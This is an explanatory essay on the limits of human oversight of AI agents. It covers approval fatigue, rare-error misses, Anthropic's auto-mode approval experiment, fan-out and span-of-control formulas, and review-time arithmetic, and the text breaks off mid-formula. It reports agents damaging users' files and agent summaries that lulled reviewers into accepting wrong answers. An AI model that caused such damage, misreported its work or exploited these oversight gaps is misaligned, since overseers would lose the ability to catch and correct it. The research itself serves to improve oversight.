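*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person approves one request after another. The term is common among people who use coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping the review when a deadline was close. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry as much as growing trust in the agent.

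The content of the requests makes the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 reports the agent had run with automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything inside the script. A request such as "Confirm score of 61 for worker 4412" gives the reviewer no more information.

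*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything.

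The agents also received updates during those months, and better code would deserve more approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they read the drop in comments as a sign of falling effort. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that inference. Reviewers also took longer to respond (a median of 13.5 hours, up from 3.9), probably because the queue was longer. The trend fits approval fatigue, but distinguishing it from justified trust would require measuring how many bad submissions got through. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these people approved only 42% of the time.

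### Why a better agent's errors are harder to notice

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

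Some of these misses happen because people accidentally press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 young adults searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half of them could press a key to reverse their last answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
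| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the rare tool but had already pressed "absent", the key they pressed almost every time because the tool was so rare. This suggests that an undo button would let people correct some bad approvals. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same effect would appear in radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of under three seconds.

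Evidence from a hospital suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment, and missed 12%. The two conditions differed in more than rarity, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with patients they believe are real. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

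As an agent improves, the person overseeing it may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the agent passes a thousand photographs and the lead looks at every one, missing errors at the same rates as the people who couldn't correct their answers. If 100 of the photographs are bad, the lead misses 19. If a better agent leaves only 20 bad ones, the lead misses about six. The company is still better off with the better agent, but the agent's errors fell fivefold while the errors that got past the lead fell only about threefold, because the lead now catches 69% of them instead of 81%.

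These numbers are only illustrative, since looking for a hammer is different from judging labels. The same pattern probably holds, though, and may be stronger for unfamiliar kinds of error. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. As a company fixes the mistakes it knows about, the remaining ones are likely to be few, varied and new to the lead.

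Telling the lead to slow down may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before each answer and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Adding known targets to the stream has worked better.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

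The largest test of how people approve an agent's requests is an Anthropic experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses the experiment to support a change the company announced that August. Most individual and team users of Claude Code, its coding agent, would no longer approve each command by default. A second AI system would judge the commands instead and block the risky ones.

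The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company that had hired the testers recorded whether they approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

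Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they saw it after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue in work with AI agents, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests in a session may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would lower the late figure even if nobody's attention changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many people were in each group. Even if attention did fall, the experiment can't show whether time, habit or rarity was responsible, because testers who saw the command later had also seen a longer run of harmless requests.

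The early figure may matter more, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early in a session approved it, before a long run of approvals could have tired them. Fatigue can't explain most of the failure. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had little reason to read closely. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was justifying a product change. I expect people would do better than 13.6% when a mistake could destroy their own work, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

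In Anthropic's data from real use, people working on their own projects approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate alone shows little, because most requests are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before it started work, which suggests they haven't stopped exercising judgment altogether. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may want something different even if the plan is sound, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

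Many users had stopped answering the requests altogether. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used which mode and for what. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

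### Checks that couldn't reveal the fault

A person can also put real effort into a check and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

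Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 8% |
| Attendance | Drops a member from a second class | 25% |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 33% |
| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 45% |
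| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 75% |

Each task had only 11 or 12 attempts, so the rates for individual tasks are rough. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. But participants' confidence hardly varied with the task, and they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

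In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required tests, but often only something generic, like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They could expose the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the total came to zero, or by reading the code carefully. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One participant, who had run test cases and the required check, explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

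These people had only six tasks, and four contained a fault, so neither a long run of approvals nor the rarity of errors can explain why they missed so much. Lack of knowledge probably explains some of it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. For a human lead, this is a separate problem from fatigue, and a shorter queue wouldn't solve it. A lead who opens a photograph and confirms that every box is tight has done a real check, but that check can't reveal a cyclist with no box.

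Participants improved from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute this to better-aimed checks, since people checked about as often as before. An obvious failure may also have briefly sharpened their attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is at most a hint that one success is enough to restore complacency.

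An agent's account of its own work can add to the false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a technology firm judge answers from a web-browsing agent. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In another study of twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The summaries attached to a lead's escalations could easily have the same effect.

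### When the approval concerns a worker

None of these experiments involved approving a cut in someone's pay. The nearest hint is a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. A lead might similarly check the photographs carefully but confirm the agent's decisions about workers with a click, and feel conscientious because of the work on the photographs.

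Decisions about workers are also harder to judge from the request alone than a command that deletes a database, which looks dangerous to anyone who can read it. A request to lower a worker's rate looks the same whether the worker has been careless or the agent has misread the guidelines, so the lead has to check the work itself.

Rarity may be less of a problem here, at least for wrong flags. Nearly half of the deactivations in the Human Rights Watch survey turned out to be mistakes, and a lead who saw errors that often would be less likely to stop looking for them. Workers can also object, which might prompt the lead to look closely, as a failed test seems to have done for the programmers. Neither helps the lead catch wrong passes, which workers don't complain about.

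The lead also has less at stake personally than a programmer, who may lose a day's work by approving a bad command. A lead who approves an unfair deduction loses nothing that day. Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they checked less when the stakes felt low. The deduction could cost the worker a month's rent, but the lead would have to remember that without any reminder on the screen.

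A change in the lead's criterion also raises a question of fairness that doesn't come up with code. The mammogram experts recalled fewer women as a session went on, but they still caught the cancers, so screening was no worse. If a lead became less willing to overrule the agent over the day, a worker whose case came up at four in the afternoon would have a worse chance than one with identical evidence at nine in the morning, even though the lead's average accuracy might look good. The cautious choice is also less clear than it is with a command, which a programmer can usually refuse with only a short delay. A lead who puts off an uncertain deduction until the next day may also be holding up the worker's pay.

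## How many workers or agents one person can supervise

Even a rested, careful lead can have too many workers to supervise. Management writers and robotics researchers have both tried to estimate the limit. In management it is the *span of control*, the number of workers one supervisor can direct effectively. In robotics it is *fan-out*, the number of machines one operator can keep working. Span of control began as a count of relationships between people, while fan-out is calculated from time.

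### Graicunas's count of relationships

The British general Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that most people can handle between three and six subordinates. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) includes a chapter in which the consultant V. A. Graicunas tries to explain why the number is so small.

Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom has a relationship with each of them alone, which makes two. Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and Harry when Dick is, which adds two more. Dick also has an opinion of Harry, and Harry of Dick, and Tom has to remember both when the two work together. That makes six relationships for two subordinates. For $n$ subordinates the total is

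$$R=n\left(\frac{2^n}{2}+n-1\right).$$

Four subordinates give $4\times(8+3)=44$ relationships, five give $5\times(16+4)=100$, and twelve give 24,708. Adding a fifth subordinate increases the group's capacity for work by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably four.

Graicunas assumed that limit rather than deriving it from the formula. He supposed that a supervisor can keep track of at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 that involve groups, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates generate. The chapter contains no measurements of supervisors at work. The formula also gives every relationship the same weight, so two people who barely speak count as much as two who share a desk.

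Graicunas exempted routine work in which subordinates have little contact with each other, which would cover most of the labelling project. If 200 people draw boxes at home and never meet, the lead has about 200 relationships to manage, while the full formula would give a number with 63 digits. The exemption would not cover AI agents that edit the same program, because one agent's change can break another's work. A company can also create links between people who never meet by having the supervising agent rank them against each other. If the agent then wrongly passes one labeller's work, another labeller may get no work the next week.

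### Why management research has no single number

Later writers accepted much larger groups for some kinds of work. In 1951 the management scholar Ralph Davis thought three to eight subordinates suitable for senior managers but allowed up to 30 for a supervisor on the shop floor. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, an economic model from 1979 that minimises the combined cost of wages and slow decisions, also found that spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy, presumably because most supervisors are there and wider spans save the most wages. The difference between levels shrinks as speed becomes more important than wages.

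The right span also depends on how similar the tasks are, how much help the workers need, how experienced the supervisor is, and how much other work the supervisor has. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, argue that research on span declined partly because so many factors affect it that nobody could study it precisely. They still think the concept is useful if researchers combine it with a theory of how leaders and workers get along.

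In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI agents. They expect the right number of agents per overseer to depend on the task, on how reliable the agents and their overseers are, and on how the organisation values accuracy against cost. Sensitive work might justify close, expensive oversight that routine work might not.

Elliott Jaques, an organisational psychologist, proposed that a manager can have as many immediate subordinates as they can know well enough to judge each one's effectiveness. This seems a sensible test for a human lead who has to confirm pay cuts and removals, and a lead with several hundred remote workers would clearly fail it. Someone who only answers technical questions might not need to know the workers that well.

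### Fan-out and the time a machine can run alone

Management writers mostly had to guess how many workers one person can supervise, but robotics researchers could measure the equivalent for robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. *Neglect time* ($NT$) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* ($IT$) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

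Suppose a coding agent works for 18 minutes before it needs help, and an engineer then takes two minutes to understand the problem and give new instructions. The agent takes up two of every 20 minutes, or a tenth of the engineer's time, so the engineer could in principle run ten such agents:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{IT+NT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1=\frac{18}{2}+1=10.$$

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. If the agents worked at half speed, each could run for 36 minutes and the engineer could manage 19 of them, but together they would get no more done than the original ten. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a more independent machine may need longer instructions. A robot that accepts only statements in formal logic might run for hours, but the time spent writing the logic could cancel the gain.

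The calculation also assumes that the agents need help one at a time, as soon as the engineer is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people who control several drones, added the time that a machine spends waiting. It may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another machine, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. With an average waiting time of $WT$,

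$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1.$$

If each coding agent waits four minutes before the engineer gets to it, the estimate falls from 10 agents to $18/(2+4)+1=4$. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the engineer within that limit would alone cut the original estimate from 10 agents to 7.

In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people, mostly military officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule. Unexpected events required them to change the plan seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, and 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Including the waits in the formula lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder sessions by 36%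 to 67%, depending on the operator's software.

The smallest drop came with the most automated software, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is similar to having a supervising agent's decisions take effect while the human lead watches. The software removed much of the work, but operators still failed to notice some problems, and the estimate fell by 36%.

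Operators struggled most with software that predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. A dashboard full of the agent's suggestions for improving the labelling project might distract a lead in the same way. Only three people used each version of the software, so the comparison is weak.

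The corrected formula is also pessimistic, because it counts the time a drone spends waiting as time the operator spent on that drone. Cummings and Mitchell intended it as an upper limit that accounts for human delays and didn't claim it would predict exactly how many machines someone could control.

### What happened when operators got more robots

The drone experiment always used four drones, so it can't show where performance begins to fall. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) varied the number. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze in eight-minute sessions. They sent the robots to collect objects and had to get every robot out before time ran out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for checking a robot's camera images.

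The number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although more of their objects came from deep inside the maze. Operators also left clearly more robots behind when they had six or eight than when they had two or four.

The gain in output therefore shrank gradually, while the losses jumped. A company that counted only the objects would choose six robots, but one that had to replace lost robots might prefer four. The experiment didn't test a team of five, and 12 people are too few to locate the jump precisely. But a human lead whose dashboard shows finished photographs could have the same problem, because output may keep growing after the lead has begun to miss things.

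The operators also got worse at choosing which robot to help next as the number of robots grew. With eight robots, they left each one alone for far longer than with two, though they spent only about two seconds less on each interaction. They usually let a robot continue until it reached its goal, whereas with two robots they kept adjusting routes that looked odd.

This is a problem for anyone trying to calculate the right team size in advance. The original formula gave a higher fan-out when Crandall and Cummings used measurements from larger teams, because neglect time had grown with the team. The version with waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were lower than the four to six robots that people handled best, as would be expected if the correction attributes too much of the waiting to the operator. Similarly, a company that measures how long its lead leaves each worker alone in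 a group of ten can't safely use that figure to plan for a group of fifty.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had already found that neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. They first measured it by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The figures were too high because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get past an obstacle. Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring how long a robot stayed active between commands in actual use.

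That measure will overstate how many workers a human lead can supervise if the lead has automation bias. Someone who trusts the supervising agent too much will leave workers alone for longer, which raises the calculated group size. The company would also have to check the quality of the work to tell whether the lead can handle a larger group or is just complacent.

The results so far come from simulations, and real machines add other problems. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, only one person per team could direct the robots that searched tunnels and caves. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its partners that usually aimed to deploy four to six ground robots. Preparing and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks, so the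 team built a software assistant, Copilot, to plan them.

The first version of Copilot reminded the operator what to do next, but the operator still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the results. This didn't scale well as the team added robots. The later version did more of the tasks itself, retried those that failed, and reported those it couldn't fix. A supervising agent that asks the lead to confirm every score would have the same problem as the first version. The later design is more attractive, but it relies on the software detecting failure, which is easier when the task is to switch on a sensor than when it is to decide whether a worker has followed the guidelines.

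### Remote supervision of self-driving cars

Studies of vehicle fleets give far higher numbers per supervisor. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, simulated a day of motorway traffic in three Californian counties with 1,097 merge points. A remote operator supervised a self-driving car only when it was about to merge and another vehicle could reach the same point within a short time. The fleet needed over 99% fewer supervisors than it would with one in every car.

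Much of the saving comes from the rarity and brevity of these moments, but it also helps that many operators share the work. Hickert and colleagues use a standard queueing formula for the proportion of cars that need an operator and find none free. If $k$ operators share the work and $a$ is the rate at which cars need help multiplied by the average time each one takes, the proportion is

$$P_k=\frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}a^i/i!}.$$

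With only one operator, this becomes $a/(1+a)$. Suppose handling every urgent case would take a fifth of a human lead's time, so $a=0.2$. One urgent case in six would then arrive while the lead was busy with another. If five leads shared five groups of that size, all five would be busy when only about 0.3% of urgent cases arrived. Each lead has the same workload in both arrangements, so the fleet figures are a poor guide to what one lead can do alone. Most photographs can wait, but a worker whose account the agent has wrongly blocked mid-shift may lose a day's pay.

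The formula also counts a car as supervised if an operator is free, whether or not the operator does the right thing. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), whose *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* is the theoretical work behind the simulation, say that safety still depends on human performance. They allow five to eight seconds for an operator to take control, based on how long people needed in at least one earlier setting. A lead who has to understand a dispute about six months of scores will need much longer.

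Motorway merges are also only one reason a car might need help. Cruise, which ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to the 2024 simulation paper. Hickert and both groups of co-authors found that preventing the need for supervision helped greatly. When self-driving cars moved over to make room for each other, the simulated system became several thousand times more reliable on average. The labelling company could similarly add scooters to the guidelines so that nobody has to escalate them.

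### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

Neither the robot formulas nor the fleet models include operator fatigue. In 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 US workers about fatigue from overseeing AI. Among those who used AI, 14% were affected, and people who used four or more tools reported lower productivity.

The survey doesn't support a limit of three AI agents per person. The workers rated their own productivity. The survey also didn't assign anyone a number of tools, so people with chaotic jobs may end up with more of them. And it counted tools rather than supervised workers. A human lead with one supervising agent and 300 labellers has one tool, while an engineer who uses four apps to write a report may be supervising nobody. The survey is some evidence that oversight tires a minority of people, but almost none about how large a group should be.

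### What a supervising agent changes

A supervising agent can make the calculated fan-out very large. Suppose that without the agent, each labeller works for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of the lead's time. The lead could then handle $55/5+1=12$ labellers. Now suppose the agent checks the work and escalates one case per labeller in an eight-hour day, and each case takes the lead two minutes. The calculation now gives $478/2+1=240$ labellers.

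But neglect time ends when the work drops below an acceptable standard, even if nobody notices. The 478 minutes are only the time until the agent asks for help. Suppose the average labeller begins to misread a guideline after 400 minutes, the agent misses it, and the lead finds out 78 minutes later. Cummings and Mitchell's formula then gives

$$\frac{400}{2+78}+1=6.$$

Six is too low as a practical limit because the formula attributes all of the unnoticed time to the lead. The lead could still answer escalations from 240 labellers, but that doesn't mean the lead can vouch for the work of all 240. Almost all of the increase from 12 to 240 depends on assuming that the work is fine when the agent is silent.

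That assumption was close to true in the maze experiment. A warning appeared beside a robot's button when the robot reached its goal, needed help with an object or had to leave the maze, and a robot without a warning was making satisfactory progress. The operators still lost more robots once they had six or more. The lead of a labelling project has less reliable signals, because a wrong pass produces no warning. But most labellers need much less steering than a robot that has to get out of a maze in eight minutes. A company therefore can't use the robot results to decide whether its lead should have 20 workers or 200, but the results suggest that good alerts won't remove the limit.

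A company could fairly say that the lead now supervises only the agent, and so has a span of control of one, if the lead had good independent evidence about the agent's judgment. A senior manager with one deputy usually has such evidence, because other people tell the manager about the deputy's bad decisions and the manager can look at results that the deputy didn't produce. If the agent writes all the reports, the lead has no easy way to judge it, and so would fail Jaques's test even with a span of one. The lead also still answers for what happens to each of the 240 people.

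The number of workers one person can supervise is harder to estimate when the workers are AI, because the agent may create more of them during a job. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that delegation between agents adds to the operator's supervisory load, leaves less time to intervene, and weakens the operator's understanding of what the system is doing. They did not test how well operators cope with these problems. A labelling company has more time than a military headquarters, but a group of AI labellers could repeat a mistake across thousands of photographs before the lead next checks the dashboard.

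Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee before fatigue sets in or too many errors get through. A useful experiment on the human lead would keep the supervising agent the same and vary the number of workers beneath it. The researchers would plant wrong passes and wrong flags, then count how many the lead caught at each group size. The experiment would have to run for weeks, because a lead who copes with 200 workers on the first day may have stopped opening photographs by the end of the second week.

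## What happens to errors when output outgrows review time

Part of the limit on group size is simple arithmetic. A human lead has a certain number of minutes a day for checking, the *review budget*, and the number of items multiplied by the minutes spent on each can't exceed it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

$$V\times L\le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is the time a proper check of one item takes, and $C$ is the reviewer's available time. Once $V\times L$ is larger than $C$, the reviewer has to skip some items or rush them, and more errors get through either way.

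Escalations also have to be handled within the same review time. At two minutes each, 180 of them would fill a 360-minute day and leave no time to check photographs that the agent had passed.

### A day with 10, 100 or 500 workers

Suppose instead that the lead has all 360 minutes for photographs the agent has passed. Each worker finishes 20 photographs a day, the agent wrongly passes 2% of them, and the lead gives every photograph the same amount of time. The result also depends on how quickly a check finds an error. Assume that after $r$ minutes the chance of missing one is

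$$0.1+0.9e^{-r}.$$

A lead who spends no time on a photograph misses any error in it, and one who spends a minute misses 43% of errors. The miss rate never drops below 10%, because a few cyclists are so well hidden that looking longer doesn't help.

| Workers | Photographs a day | Time for each | Wrong passes | Caught by the lead | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1.8 minutes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
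| 100 | 2,000 | 10.8 seconds | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.2 seconds | 200 | 6 | 194 |

About one finished photograph in 200 is wrong when the company has ten workers. With 500 workers, the error rate rises to nearly one in 50, almost what it would be with no lead.

The number of errors the lead catches hardly changes between 100 and 500 workers. For very short checks, the chance of catching an error is close to $0.9r$. Doubling the number of photographs doubles the number of errors but halves $r$, so the lead is half as likely to catch each one. Under these assumptions, the lead could catch at most about 6.5 errors a day. A company that judged its lead by corrections made would see three a day, then six, then six again, and might conclude that quality had not declined. Naito makes a similar point about institutions, which can respond only to the errors that somebody finds.

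### A minimum reading time

The lead has to open the picture, take in the street, and remember what the guidelines require before a check can find anything. The curve leaves out this setup time and treats every second as adding to the chance of catching an error. Its prediction that 2,000 glances catch slightly more errors than a few hundred careful checks is therefore hard to believe.

Suppose that a check shorter than 30 seconds finds nothing, and that the curve applies from 30 seconds onwards. The lead can then make at most 720 useful checks a day, enough to cover the output of 36 workers but not 37. With 100 workers, a lead who opened all 2,000 photographs would have less than 30 seconds for each and would catch no errors. Checking a random 720 for 30 seconds each would catch about five.

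Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that real review has a threshold like this. They consider software teams in which AI agents write code faster than people can understand it. They argue that once reviewers have less time per decision than they need to work out what a change does and how it could fail, review stops working as a check instead of gradually getting worse. Reviewers still sign off, but they rely on something quicker to look at, such as whether the automated tests passed.

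They have not measured where the threshold lies, and say their argument depends only on there being one. It also depends on a rule that a person must approve every decision individually. A lead who is allowed to leave some photographs unopened can still spend 30 seconds on each of the others. A company that requires its lead to sign off on everything could therefore end up with less checking than one that requires sign-off on a third. Partial review is easier to accept for photographs than for removals, since every worker facing removal would want the lead to read their case.

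Romanchuk and Bondar also think that more automated tests make the problem worse, because reviewers spend their limited time on the test results and look at the code less. Automation can still save reviewers time where it settles a question completely. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of AI and work, machines can do a fixed share of the checking at any volume, and people have to do the rest. If machines can do a fifth and people have time for half of the remainder, the checked share is $0.2+0.8\times0.5=60\%$. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the remainder, and the checked share falls to 40%. A script can confirm that every box in ten thousand photographs has a label and lies inside the picture, but it can't find a cyclist who has no box. The lead still has to spend time looking for missing boxes or rely on the agent's judgment.

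### Patent examiners with less time per application

The miss curve is an assumption, but there is good evidence from the US Patent Office that real reviewers let more errors through when they have less time. Examiners there get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to separate the effect of time from differences between examiners.

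Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted time per application by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner at the lowest grade in the study gets 45.1 hours for a patent application about artificial intelligence, and one at the highest gets 23.4. The law also favours the applicant, because an examiner has to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it, and finding a reason takes work. The lead of the labelling project has a similar default, because a photograph goes into the training set unless someone objects to it.

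Senior examiners might be more generous for reasons unrelated to time, so Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Their data covered more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better inventions.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. Between the lowest and highest grades, review time roughly halved and the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounted for years of experience. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68%.

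The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by US examiners at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those granted by examiners at the lowest. After promotion, examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions that a patent cites, a rough sign that they searched less. They also based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness, which is the slowest objection to make because the examiner usually has to piece it together from several older documents.

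However, the last two promotions change supervision as well as hours. They let examiners sign off on some or all of their own decisions, and an examiner with less supervision might put in less effort. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no such authority. Among examiners who stayed at one grade for years, the rate eventually drifted down, then jumped at the next promotion. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may still have relaxed their oversight informally.

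Frakes and Wasserman's follow-up on drug patents (2020, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*) makes the time explanation more convincing. In 2010 the patent office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, and the patents they issued then scored better on a measure of validity. The follow-up concentrates on secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug. After a promotion, the likelihood that an examiner's secondary patents were valid fell by 10 percentage points. It did not fall for patents on the active ingredient, which examiners can check more quickly.

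Within a year of the promotion, the validity of the secondary patents had returned to its earlier level, so people can apparently adapt to a moderate cut in review time. This is somewhat reassuring for a lead whose group grows by a tenth, but much less so for one whose time per photograph falls from 1.8 minutes to 10.8 seconds. The patent studies support the direction of the effect, but they can't show how errors would vary with review time in the labelling project, because examiners have hours rather than seconds and nobody knows exactly how many of the additional patents were mistakes.

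### When escaped errors come back

In the worked example, an error that gets past review has no further consequences for the lead. In practice, an engineer may discover the missing cyclist in March, and the lead then has to find out which guideline the agent misread and which other photographs the mistake affected. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model how this *rework* affects a team already short of time.

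Their model starts with tasks that arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and join a queue for human attention. The AI drafts an answer to each task at almost no human cost. A reviewer spends $r$ hours checking it, and an error escapes with a probability that falls as $r$ grows, along a curve of the same shape as the one above. An escaped error later returns and takes a further $R$ hours of the same team's time. The human time that a task finally consumes is therefore

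$$T=\begin{cases} r & \text{if no error escapes,}\\ r+R & \text{if one does.}\end{cases}$$

In their main example, reviewing each task takes half an hour, and 15% of tasks come back for correction, which takes about two hours and 20 minutes on average. The average task therefore takes $0.5+0.15\times2.33=0.85$ hours. Doing the task by hand takes one hour, so the AI seems to save 15% of the team's time.

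The saving doesn't guarantee a shorter queue. For a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

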